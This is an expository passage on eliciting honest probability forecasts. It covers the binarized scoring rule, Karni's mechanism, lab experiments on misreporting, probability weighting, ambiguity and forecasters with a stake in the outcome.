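The best-known version comes from Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, which they published in 2013. For a yes-or-no event, it has four steps:

1. The forecaster reports a probability r.
2. The payer observes the outcome and works out her squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the event happened and r² if it did not.
3. He draws a number K between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
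4. She wins the prize if her squared error is smaller than K.

If she reports 0.75 and the event happens, her squared error is 0.0625. She wins if K is larger than that, which happens 93.75% of the time, so her chance of winning equals her quadratic score.

The payer can also run the rule without squaring anything, by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if her report is above the smaller number when the event happens, or below the larger number when it doesn't. If she reports 0.75 and the event happens, she loses only if both numbers exceed 0.75, which has a probability of 0.25², or 6.25%.

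Hossain and Okui designed the procedure to work with other measures of error too. Squared error elicits the mean of a quantity, and absolute error the median. But the range of K has to cover every possible error, which is a problem for quantities with no natural limit, such as a company's earnings. Once an error exceeds the range, making it larger doesn't reduce the forecaster's chance of winning any further. Hossain and Okui prove that her best report still approaches the mean as the range widens, provided she gives little weight to extreme values. However, doubling the range halves the effect of any error on her chance of winning, which weakens the incentive.

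### Karni's mechanism

Edi Karni proposed a different procedure in 2009, which David Grether and Charles Holt had suggested independently. It adapts Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's 1964 method for finding the lowest price at which someone would sell an object.

1. The forecaster reports a probability r.
2. The payer draws a number y between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If y is below r, she wins the prize if the event happens.
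4. If y is above r, she wins the prize with probability y, which he settles with a second random draw.

Her report therefore determines whether she bets on the event or takes the lottery. If she believes the event has probability 0.75, she should want the bet whenever y is below 0.75 and the lottery whenever y is above it, and reporting 0.75 gives her that. If she reports 0.5 and the payer draws 0.6, she gets the lottery, with a 60% chance of the prize, when she believes the bet would have given her a 75% chance.

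Her overall chance of winning is

pr + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

If her belief is 0.75, an honest report wins the prize 78.1% of the time and a report of 0.5 wins it 75% of the time. A misreport lowers her chance of winning by half as much as under the binarized rule. Karni's mechanism is equivalent to awarding half the quadratic score in lottery tickets and adding a 50% chance of the prize whenever the event happens. That added chance doesn't affect her best report.

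Karni's mechanism has the advantage that an agent can find her best report by considering each value of y separately. Under the binarized rule, she has to average her chance of winning if the event happens with her chance if it doesn't.

### What lottery tickets do not solve

The payer still has to be able to observe the outcome. In Karni's mechanism he can settle the payment without observing it when y is above r, but he can't know in advance that this will happen.

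The prize must also be worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. The farmer who values money twice as much in a drought therefore still overstates the probability of one. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when the forecaster has a personal stake in the event. They cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule works in that case unless the payer knows the forecaster's utility function completely.

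The binarized rule also depends on how she treats a compound lottery, which is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. The first stage is whether the event happens, and the second is the payer's draw of K. The proof assumes that she cares only about her overall chance of winning. Chances of 93.75% and 43.75%, weighted by her belief, are then worth the same to her as a single chance of 81.25%. Someone who prefers to have a similar chance whether or not the event happens has a reason to move her report towards one half, even though paying in lottery tickets removes the reason that comes from a curved utility of money.

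Finally, she has to understand the rule, or at least believe the payer when he tells her that honesty gives her the best chance, and trust him to make the random draws fairly.

### Comparisons with payment in money

A 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink gave reason to doubt the method before Hossain and Okui tested it. The participants paid in lottery tickets departed further from risk-neutral behaviour than those paid in money.

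Hossain and Okui told 153 students at Hokkaido University how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, then asked for the probability of drawing a particular colour, so the students already had the right answer. After ten practice rounds, each student answered one question paid in money under the quadratic score and one paid in lottery tickets under the binarized rule, where winning the lottery added 600 yen to the student's earnings and losing subtracted 200. The root-mean-square error was about 13 percentage points under the quadratic score and 10 under the binarized rule. More risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50% under the quadratic score, but risk attitudes had no detectable effect under the binarized rule.

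The binarized rule improved reports more at low probabilities than at high ones. In a straight-line fit to the answers, the average report for a true probability of 10% was 17% under the quadratic score and 12% under the binarized rule. For a true probability of 90%, the averages were 84% and 85%. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that students paid in tickets reported the true probability on average.

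In a second experiment, 62 students predicted companies' earnings from analysts' forecasts. Their uncertainty was symmetric around the mean, so in theory even risk-averse people would report the mean when paid in money. Hossain and Okui found no significant difference between the rules, as they expected.

In *Replication* (2020), Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh repeated the urn experiment with 120 people in Melbourne. Each student in Hokkaido had read the instructions for both rules and could have guessed the purpose of the study, so Erkal and colleagues compared people who had so far seen only one rule. They also kept all the data, whereas Hossain and Okui had dropped some of the largest errors. For probabilities other than one half, risk-averse participants were wrong by 9 percentage points on average under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic score. The other participants were about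 equally accurate under both.

This is good evidence that paying in tickets reduces the distortion caused by risk aversion. However, reports under the binarized rule weren't fully honest in either experiment. On the Melbourne questions where the true probability wasn't one half, it differed from one half by 32.5 percentage points on average, but reports under the binarized rule differed by only about 24.

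### What people report when they know their chances

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) kept the binarized rule the same and varied only what people knew about the payments. If the incentives encourage honesty, people should be more honest when they know what they are.

The participants were students in Pittsburgh, and each played ten rounds. In each round the computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the screen showed the probability of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The participant then reported how likely red was, for a chance to win $8. Because participants had just been told the probability, Danz and colleagues could count any different answer as a false report. Later in the round, participants saw balls drawn from the urn and updated their answers.

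About 60 people took part in each of five treatments. All of them read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

- In the Information treatment, participants also read how the rule worked, saw their chance of winning under each urn for any answer they considered, and learned after each round what chance they had earned.
- The Calculator treatment added a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance.
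- In the Description treatment, participants read the version of the rule with two random numbers but saw no chances of winning.
- In the No Information treatment, they learned only the size of the prize and that honesty was best.
- The Feedback treatment was the same, except that after each round participants saw the chance they had earned.

The last three columns of the table cover only the questions where the stated probability was not 50%.

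| Treatment | False reports, all questions | False reports | Moved towards 50% | Moved towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

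People who saw the full incentives gave false reports about twice as often as people who saw none. Of those with full information, 15% reported the stated probability in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those without it. The average false report by people with full information was off by 17 percentage points. When participants later had to update their answers and the correct answer was well away from 50%, those with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% of cases for those without it.

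The Feedback treatment confirms that people become less honest as they learn about the payments, with the rate of false reports rising within a few rounds. But it gives little support for a pull towards the centre, because most false reports in the last two rounds moved towards the nearer extreme. A possible reason is that participants saw only their chance of winning with the urn the computer chose. Someone who reports 80% and then sees a 96% chance may notice that a more extreme report would have raised it, without seeing how much that report would have lowered her chance with the other urn.

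*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This supports the calculations but doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

These results are compatible with the evidence in favour of the binarized rule, because lottery tickets can distort reports less than money does but more than a plain request for an honest answer. Danz and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the quadratic score with money payments, and information again raised the rate of false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

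### Choosing among the payments themselves

Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose directly among the payments. The options were eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, which matched reports of 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For example, the pair for a report of 80% gave a 96% chance of $8 if the red ticket counted and a 36% chance if the blue one did. Participants knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in the other.

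Most people didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% chose a pair between the best one and the centre, and 19.8% chose one nearer the extreme. With a 30% chance, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%. Random choice can't explain the lean towards the centre in the 30% case, because only two pairs lay on that side of the best one, while three lay on the other.

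Choices among tickets were more scattered than reports in the main experiment. Participants in that experiment had read that honesty was best, while people choosing among tickets had no such guidance. Many of the honest reports seem to have come from people who followed that advice rather than comparing the chances and finding that honesty gave the best one.

### Explanations for the false reports

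As with money payments, small misreports barely lower the expected payoff. Someone who knows that the urn has an 80% chance of being red wins 84% of the time if she reports 80% and 83% of the time if she reports 70%. With a prize of $8, that difference is worth eight cents. But reporting 70% raises her chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. The trade can look even better when she is nearly certain. Reporting 89% instead of 99% raises her chance of winning if the urn is blue from 2% to 21%, and lowers it by about one percentage point if the urn is red. These small losses make misreporting tolerable, but they don't explain why people shift their reports towards 50%, because a misreport of the same size in either direction lowers the expected payoff equally.

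Some people misjudge which answer gives the best chance of winning. One participant explained reporting 50% by saying "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways", and another believed that accepting 75% each time would make the most money. The calculator should help such people. It reduced the share of reports that moved towards the centre from 28.3% to 16.9%, and barely changed the share that moved towards the extreme. It mainly helped participants who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it.

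Danz and colleagues compare treatments to divide the false reports that participants with full information gave on questions away from 50% by cause. They attribute about 38% of these reports to the task itself, since that many occurred even without information, about 25% to failure to combine the two chances, and the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives. The last group could include reports from people who understand their overall chance but still want some protection against the less likely urn. These shares are rough, because each treatment had only about 60 participants and the calculator's effect on false reports for these questions was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

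The rule's complexity alone does not fully explain the misreporting. Participants in the Description treatment read the same complicated rule but saw no numbers, and they misreported at about the same rate as people who knew nothing about the rule. Danz and colleagues doubt that these participants worked out what the description implied for their chances.

Risk aversion shouldn't affect reports under the binarized rule, and participants' risk attitudes didn't predict their false reports. More surprisingly, risk attitudes didn't predict false reports under the quadratic score with money either, although two earlier studies, one by Hossain and Okui and one by Erkal and colleagues, had found such a link. If Danz and colleagues are right, risk aversion doesn't explain all of the shift in reports towards one half that economists have attributed to it under money payments, and paying in lottery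 tickets won't remove the rest.

### Effects on research that uses elicited beliefs

A pull towards the centre can change a study's conclusion. In 2007 Niederle and Vesterlund found that men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 142 students, using the binarized rule to ask each student their chance of ranking first in a group of four.

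Among students who didn't see the chances behind the payments, men rated their probability of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after controlling for performance. In this group, controlling for confidence reduced the gender gap in choosing the tournament from 26 to 15 percentage points. Among students who saw the chances, the confidence gap was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and controlling for confidence didn't reduce the gap in choosing the tournament. A researcher with data from only the second group would have concluded that confidence didn't contribute to that gap.

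If researchers withheld the details of the payment rule, honesty would depend more on the payer's assurance than on the payments. Few participants would object, since only one person in 60 asked to see the exact rule in the No Information treatment. But the Feedback treatment suggests that their honesty may not last once they start to see what their answers earn, and professional forecasters with large sums at stake would probably work out the rule for themselves.

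### Comparisons with no payment for accuracy

If people are more honest when they know less about the incentives, payment may be unnecessary. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the binarized rule and a version of Karni's mechanism with unpaid introspection, in which people just say what they believe. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by the research network that published the paper, both payment methods took participants longer and seemed harder to them, and neither made the answers more accurate on average. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than introspection. Errors were also larger under Karni's mechanism, but less systematic.

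People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under Karni's mechanism, as did people who found it difficult and put in more effort. Neither pattern appeared under the binarized rule. This fits how the procedures work, because going through Karni's mechanism one draw at a time can lead a careful person to the honest answer, while looking closely at the binarized rule mostly shows her how little she loses by evening out her chances. However, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, an earlier online comparison by Burdea and Woon, found Karni's mechanism the hardest of the methods to understand.

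Experiments with known probabilities are an easy test for unpaid answers. The participant already knows the right answer and has no reason to hide it, so payment can't make her answer more accurate and can only distract her. A forecaster who has to spend a week on research needs some reward for doing it well, and these experiments don't measure whether lottery tickets provide one.

In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many experiments of this kind. Some observe how people behave under a payment scheme, and others observe how people choose among the payments it offers. They conclude that the most popular ways of paying people to state their beliefs discourage honest reports.

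One response is to ask for less precision. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson suggested in their 2022 experimental paper that researchers could pay people for naming the most likely outcome, or ask only whether a probability is above some threshold that matters for the study. With lottery tickets, the payer can test a threshold of 30% by offering a choice between the prize if the event happens and a 30% chance of the prize. Someone who believes the event has a 20% probability reduces her chance of winning by ten percentage points if she chooses wrongly. Under the binarized rule, misreporting her belief by ten percentage points reduces her chance by only one percentage point.

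## Agents who do not maximise expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser's utility may be nonlinear in money, but she weights the utility of each payment by its probability. Many people don't weight payments this way. Some treat a 90% chance as if it were smaller and a 1% chance as if it were larger. Others have only a range of probabilities in mind, not a single one. Nonlinear utility explains neither departure, and both change which report is best for the agent under a proper scoring rule.

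### Probability weighting

Rank-dependent utility is the standard model of people who distort probabilities. Someone who faces two possible payments gives weight w(p) to the better one, where p is its probability, and 1 − w(p) to the worse one. The weighting function w rises from 0 to 1, and a person with w(p) = p is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. An event with probability p therefore has weight w(p) if it brings the better payment and 1 − w(1 − p) if it brings the worse one.

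Suppose the forecaster's utility is linear, so that only the weighting matters. Under the quadratic score, a report r above 0.5 pays more if the event happens, so she values it at

w(p)·[1 − (1 − r)²] + [1 − w(p)]·[1 − r²].

This is the expected score of an ordinary forecaster whose belief is w(p), and it is highest at r = w(p). For reports below 0.5 the event brings the worse payment, and the same argument gives r = 1 − w(1 − p). Most people are pessimists, for whom w(p) and w(1 − p) add up to no more than 1. A pessimist's best report is

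- w(p), if that is above 0.5,
- 1 − w(1 − p), if that is below 0.5, and
- exactly 0.5 otherwise.

Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, illustrate the problem with the function w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65). With linear utility it gives these reports:

| Belief | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
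| Report | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

A forecaster with any belief from 0.43 to 0.57 reports 0.5. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.55. If she raises her report slightly above 0.5, she gains a little if the event happens and loses the same amount if it doesn't. But the event now brings the better payment, so she gives it a weight of only 0.49, and the loss outweighs the gain. If she lowers her report instead, she gets the better payment when the event doesn't happen. She gives that outcome a weight of 0.42, so the loss again outweighs the gain and she stays at 0.5.

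Risk aversion alone can't produce or widen this flat stretch, because a report of 0.5 pays the same whichever outcome occurs, so an extra dollar is worth the same in both cases. Kothiyal and colleagues note that studies often find a large share of reports at exactly 0.5. They think it more plausible that people with many different beliefs report 0.5 than that so many people believe the probability is exactly 0.5.

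Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, combines rank-dependent weights with a reference point. People judge payments as gains or losses from that point, and losses count for more than equal gains. When all payments are gains, the theory treats a choice between two payments as rank-dependent utility does. Using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson find in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory* (2018) that the flat stretch runs up to a belief of 0.646.

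Loss aversion can pull reports toward 0.5 even without probability weighting. Suppose the payer subtracts 0.75 from every quadratic score, so that a report of 0.5 earns nothing whether or not the event happens, and any other report risks a loss. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. If that is the only distortion, the weighted-outcome formula gives a report of p / [p + 2.25(1 − p)] for an agent whose belief p is above 0.69. Everyone with a belief between 0.31 and 0.69 reports 0.5. The payer can correct for this by dividing every loss by 2.25, if that is the right number for the agent and he knows what she counts as a loss.

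### Calibrating each person on known chances

A payer who knew the forecaster's utility and weighting functions could infer her belief from her report. *A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to do this without measuring either function. The payer asks her to report probabilities for events with known chances, such as rolls of dice, under the same scoring rule. He then infers her belief about the uncertain event by finding the known chance for which she gave the same report.

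Suppose she has square-root utility and the weighting function above. Her best report is 0.61 for a roll that succeeds 75 times in 100. If she also reports 0.61 for a rise in a share price, the payer infers that she believes the rise has a probability of 0.75. He doesn't need to know how much of the distortion comes from her utility and how much from her weighting.

In the experiment, participants saw graphs of real share prices from January to June of an unnamed year and judged the probability that the price ended the year in a marked range. They made 100 such judgments, then 20 about rolls of two ten-sided dice. A quadratic score determined the points, and a perfect forecast earned 10,000.

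The instructions by Offerman and colleagues describe three versions of the experiment. In one, the experimenters drew one of the 120 judgments at random and paid up to €20 for it. In another, they paid for all 120, up to €20 in total, so no single answer was worth more than 17 cents. In the third, they also paid for all the judgments but asked for "numbers" instead of probabilities.

Participants first read that if 35 of 100 similar statements were true, answering 35% each time would earn the most points. They then read that the real questions had no right or wrong answer and that they should choose what they liked best. Danz and colleagues, by contrast, told their participants that honesty gave the best chance of winning. The neutral wording makes sense for calibration because the payer wants to measure how people respond to the payments, and advice to be honest could hide that response.

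On the dice questions, the 93 participants answered 50% about 15% of the time, though it was the right answer only 5% of the time. Kothiyal and colleagues nonetheless judge that the flat stretch wasn't prominent in these data. In an earlier experiment that also corrected for risk attitudes and probability weighting, people tended to report their true beliefs (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001, *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*). The size of the distortion evidently varies between groups, which is a reason to calibrate people individually.

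Offerman and colleagues tested whether the corrected beliefs about the shares were consistent, because they had no way to know what participants really believed. The probabilities of two separate price ranges should add up to the probability of the combined range. Participants' reports violated this, and the correction reduced the violations without eliminating them. So part of the inconsistency came from how people respond to payments. The rest might reflect careless judgment, or a dislike of betting on unknown chances, which bets on dice can't reveal because the chances are known.

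### Keeping the payments in the same order

Calibration can't recover a forecaster's belief where her reports are flat. If she reports 0.5 for known chances of 45%, 50% and 55%, a report of 0.5 on an uncertain event could mean any of them. The payer also never sees how much weight she would give an unlikely event if it brought the better payment, because under the quadratic score it always brings the worse one. To deal with this second problem, Offerman and colleagues assumed that her beliefs in an event and in its absence add up to 1.

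Kothiyal and colleagues solve both problems with a bonus. If a perfect forecast earns $100, the payer adds $100 whenever the event happens, whatever the report. The bonus does not change what an expected-value maximiser reports. But it ensures that every report pays more if the event happens than if it does not. This property, called comonotonicity, means that the event's weight is always w(p). A forecaster with linear utility then reports w(p) for every belief p. Beliefs of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 lead to reports of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.49, which the payer can tell apart.

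The bonus makes reports more informative but not more honest. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility and a belief of 0.75 reports 0.694 under the plain quadratic score. With the bonus she reports 0.63, because the bonus makes her much richer if the event happens, so she cares less about her score in that case. Her reports are useful only if the payer also runs the calibration. Kothiyal and colleagues warn that even then he learns little where reports rise slowly with belief, since a small error in her report causes a large error in the inferred belief. Their paper is theoretical, and they don't test the rule on people.

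Carvalho and colleagues extend the bonus to any number of outcomes by giving each outcome its own non-overlapping band of payments. They suggest giving the lowest band to the outcome the payer thinks most likely. If the payer thinks an event has probability 0.1, he expects a $100 bonus for the event to cost him $10 on average, while the same bonus for its absence would cost $90.

They also show that the flat stretch appears wherever the two payments are equal, which need not be at 0.5. A $50 bonus when the event doesn't happen moves that point to 0.75, and a forecaster with linear utility and the weighting function above then reports 0.75 for every belief between 0.81 and 0.86. A payer who can't afford the full bonus could use a smaller one to put the flat stretch where he expects no beliefs to fall.

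### Beliefs and decision weights

If a forecaster maximises expected utility, paying her u⁻¹(S), where u is her utility function and S is a proper score, makes honesty optimal. This payment isn't enough if she also weights probabilities. According to Carvalho and colleagues, Carvalho showed in 2015 that such a forecaster, under a rule tailored to her utility, reports her decision weights (the weights she gives to the payments) rather than her beliefs.

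With three outcomes, probability weighting can make a forecaster report the wrong order of likelihood. Suppose a forecaster with the weighting function above thinks the best-paid outcome has probability 0.2, the middle one 0.3 and the worst-paid one 0.5. She gives the best-paid outcome a weight of w(0.2) = 0.256. The top two together get w(0.5) = 0.455, which leaves 0.199 for the middle one. So she reports 0.256, 0.199 and 0.545, although she thinks the middle outcome is more likely than the best-paid one.

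If the payer knows w, he can recover her beliefs from her reports one outcome at a time, starting with the best-paid. A report of 0.256 for that outcome implies a belief of 0.2. The reports for the two best-paid outcomes sum to 0.455, which implies a combined belief of 0.5, so her belief in the middle outcome is 0.3. This method requires the ranking of the payments to stay the same whatever she reports, which is why Carvalho and colleagues build their procedure on comonotonic rules.

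Under prospect theory, the payer also has to know whether the forecaster sees the payments as gains or losses, because people weight the probabilities of gains and losses differently. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions and linear values, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 reports 0.61 if every payment is a gain and 0.74 if every payment is a loss. The payer could move her report from 0.61 to 0.74 by subtracting $100 from every payment, which would not change an expected-value maximiser's report.

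The tailored and comonotonic rules elicit decision weights, so the payer can recover beliefs only by inverting a weighting function that he measured on known chances. This assumes that the agent weights a 75% belief about a share price as she weights a 75% chance with dice. Kothiyal and colleagues accept this interpretation to stay close to tradition, but say that decision theorists haven't agreed how much of people's response to unknown chances reflects their beliefs and how much reflects their attitudes.

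Paying in lottery tickets avoids the distortion from probability weighting only if the forecaster works out her overall chance of winning the prize before distorting it. She then still wants that chance to be as large as possible, because w rises with p, so honesty is optimal for any weighting function. If she weights the event and the payer's random draw separately, tickets don't remove the distortion.

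### Forecasters with a range of probabilities

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because they would have to think red and black each have less than an even chance of being drawn from the second urn. Daniel Ellsberg described this puzzle in 1961, and economists call the dislike of unknown chances ambiguity aversion.

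In a well-known model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, an agent has a set of probabilities and judges each gamble by its lowest expected value across the set. Under the quadratic score, the expected payment for a report r is

1 − r² + p(2r − 1).

For reports above 0.5, the expected payment rises with p, so it is lowest at the bottom of her range. For reports below 0.5, it is lowest at the top. The table lists this minimum for several reports.

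| Report | Range 0.6 to 0.8 | Range 0.4 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A forecaster who has a range of probabilities reports the number in it closest to 0.5. If her range is 0.6 to 0.8, she reports 0.6, and if it is 0.4 to 0.7, she reports 0.5. The payer therefore can't distinguish someone who is sure the chance is 0.6 from someone who thinks it could be anything from 0.6 to 1.

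A worst-case forecaster reports the member of her set at which G, the curve of expected earnings from the first section, is lowest. Chambers and colleagues credit this general result to Grünwald and Dawid (2004). For the quadratic score, the lowest point of the whole curve is at 0.5. *Proper scoring rules for general decision models* (Chambers, 2008) proves that her report always belongs to her set, and that for any member of the set, some scoring rule leads her to announce it.

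A bonus of the kind that Kothiyal and colleagues use is enough to change which probability the forecaster reports from her range of 0.6 to 0.8. Adding $60 to the payment when the event doesn't happen moves the lowest point of G from 0.5 to 0.8, so she reports 0.8. With a $40 bonus, she reports 0.7. Karni's mechanism has a built-in bonus when the event happens, which puts the lowest point at zero, so she reports the bottom of her range, 0.6.

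Small stakes reduce misreports under constant absolute risk aversion, but they don't help here. Scaling down the payments shrinks G but doesn't change where in the range its lowest point falls.

These predictions depend on how well the worst-case model describes agents' choices. Chambers and colleagues cite a test, using data from another experiment, in which the model explained choices no better than ordinary expected utility, even when the latter allowed for risk aversion.

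### Why no rule elicits the whole range

Chambers proves that a payer who asks for the range itself cannot find payments that always make the honest range the best answer. His theorem covers risk-neutral agents whose weights for events need not add up to 1 but follow a strict regularity condition. It therefore also rules out such payments for any larger class that includes these agents, such as all agents who judge by the worst case.

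With two outcomes, we can see why by counting. Whatever range she reports, the rule pays her one amount if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The value of that report to her depends only on the bottom of her actual range if the first amount is at least as large as the second, and only on the top otherwise. Suppose there are nine forecasters, whose ranges combine a bottom of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 with a top of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

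Suppose two forecasters' ranges have the same bottom, and each forecaster's payments are at least as large when the event happens as when it doesn't. The two forecasters value those pairs of payments identically, so they can't both strictly prefer their own. So at most three of the nine forecasters, one for each bottom, can have payments of that kind and strictly prefer them. By the same argument, at most three can strictly prefer payments that are larger when the event doesn't happen. At least three forecasters therefore have no strict reason to report their own range.

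The payer could try to learn both ends of the forecaster's range by asking two questions and tossing a coin to decide which one to pay for. One question would carry a $100 bonus if the event happens, to learn the bottom of the range, and the other a $100 bonus if it doesn't, to learn the top. If the forecaster judges each question separately, a range of 0.6 to 0.8 produces reports of 0.6 and 0.8. But if she judges the whole arrangement by its worst case, the two bonuses cancel out and she reports 0.6 both times, exactly as someone with a single belief of 0.6 would. Whether the scheme works therefore depends on how she thinks about the coin toss, which the payer can't observe.

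Probability weighting can also make a forecaster with a single belief behave as if she had a range of probabilities. The forecaster with linear utility who believes 0.75 gives the event a weight of 0.64 when she is paid more if it happens. When she is paid more if it doesn't happen, she gives its absence a weight of 0.29, which leaves 0.71 for the event. Under any scoring rule with two outcomes, she therefore behaves like a worst-case forecaster whose range is 0.64 to 0.71. Her actual belief lies outside that range, so even a payer who learned both ends would be misled unless he had also calibrated her on dice, whose probabilities are known.

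### Honesty without a single number

A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% reports 50% under the quadratic score. The report is honest in a weak sense, because she doesn't rule out 50%. But it depends as much on the payer's formula as on her beliefs about the weather. Three payers offering different bonuses could get reports of 50%, 60% and 70% from her and mistake them for three different opinions. If honesty means conveying what she thinks, she has to be able to report the range and have an incentive to do so.

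The obvious ways of scoring a range discourage an agent from reporting one. Suppose the payer averages the quadratic scores of the range's two ends. Reporting a range of 0.6 to 0.8 then earns her 0.01 less than reporting 0.7, whether or not the event happens. No agent who wants money would report the range, however little she knows about the event.

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this kind of result. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that, under plausible conditions on how to measure accuracy, a concern for accuracy can't require anyone to hold a range of probabilities. Defenders of ranges answer that evidence is sometimes too thin to support one number, and that a measure that always favours one is measuring the wrong thing. The dispute matters less to a payer, because if a forecaster thinks in ranges, even mistakenly, a single reported number doesn't show how unsure she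 is.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for ranges. They instead proposed a score with several parts, which compares two forecasts on the first part and uses each later part only to break ties. Such a score can rank forecasts, but the payer can't turn it into dollars, because if he paid anything for the later parts, a forecaster would give up some of the first part to earn more on them.

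## Forecasters with something else at stake

The people who know most about an event often have a stake in it. An analyst may own shares in the company she follows, and an economist may care more about her reputation than about a forecasting fee. A scoring rule takes only the payment into account, so honesty may not be best for a forecaster with other things to gain or lose.

### Reports as insurance

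Suppose an analyst believes that a company will fail with probability 0.2. She owns its shares, so she will have $40,000 if it survives and $10,000 if it fails. If she is risk-neutral, the shares don't affect her report, because she loses the same $30,000 if the company fails, whatever she reports. For the same reason, merely preferring one outcome doesn't change a report, as Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy*.

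If she has square-root utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a failure, because √40,000 is twice √10,000. The weighted-outcome formula then gives a best report of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33. Overstating the risk in this way is a form of hedging, because it earns her more from the score if the company fails, which is when she most needs the money.

Fixed savings can make the distortion from risk aversion negligible, but the analyst's wealth depends on the event. Small stakes don't help either, because she reports about 0.33 whether a perfect forecast earns $100 or $1. A payer who knew her holdings and utility function could halve her reported odds to recover her actual probability of 0.2. However, investors who follow professional forecasts usually can't see what the forecasters own.

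Experimenters create the same opportunity when they pay someone both for a choice and for a related belief. A player who gains if her opponent cooperates can insure herself by understating the probability that he will. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Blanco and co-authors that found evidence of such hedging in some problems. The usual remedy is to pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that the player cannot use one payment to insure against a loss on the other.

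Paying for only one task, chosen at random, doesn't help when the forecast is about the forecaster's own choice. Suppose a quiz question has five possible answers. A student knows that one is wrong and thinks the other four are equally likely. A right answer pays $5, and a quadratic score pays up to $10 for her stated probability of being right. If she tries her best, she expects $1.25 for the answer and $8.13 for the forecast, or $9.38 in total. If she picks the answer she knows is wrong and reports a probability of zero, she earns $10. Paying for one task at random halves both expected totals, so she still does better by failing on purpose.

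Karni's mechanism solves this problem for a single question, because an honest forecaster's chance of winning the prize rises with her probability of being right. But Pęski and Stewart prove that on a test with many such questions, no payment can strictly reward students for honestly reporting their probability of scoring above a fixed mark without giving some of them a reason to change their answers. The experimenter can safely ask students for their expected score instead.

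### When money is worth more after one outcome

The value of money can depend on the event even if the forecaster has no financial stake in it. In an example from Tsakas, the forecaster's husband is paralysed and may recover within a year, and she would value extra money more if he did. If she would value it twice as much and believes he has an even chance of recovering, she reports a probability of 0.67.

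A payer can't detect this by offering her different bets. Take any payment of A dollars if her husband recovers and B dollars if he doesn't. She values it at

0.5 × 2A + 0.5 × B = A + 0.5B.

Another woman thinks recovery has a probability of 2/3 and values money equally in both cases. She values the same payment at (2/3)A + (1/3)B, which is two-thirds of the first woman's valuation. The two women therefore rank all payments in the same order and give the same report under every scoring rule, although one believes the probability is 1/2 and the other 2/3.

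Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that procedures like Karni's mechanism have the same problem, and the 1995 proof by Karni and Safra extends this result to scoring rules in general. Paying in lottery tickets doesn't help the payer here, just as it didn't with the farmer, because the expression above stays the same if A and B are the wife's chances of winning a prize instead of dollars.

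Leonard Savage, whose theory derives people's probabilities from their choices among bets, knew of this gap. He told Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

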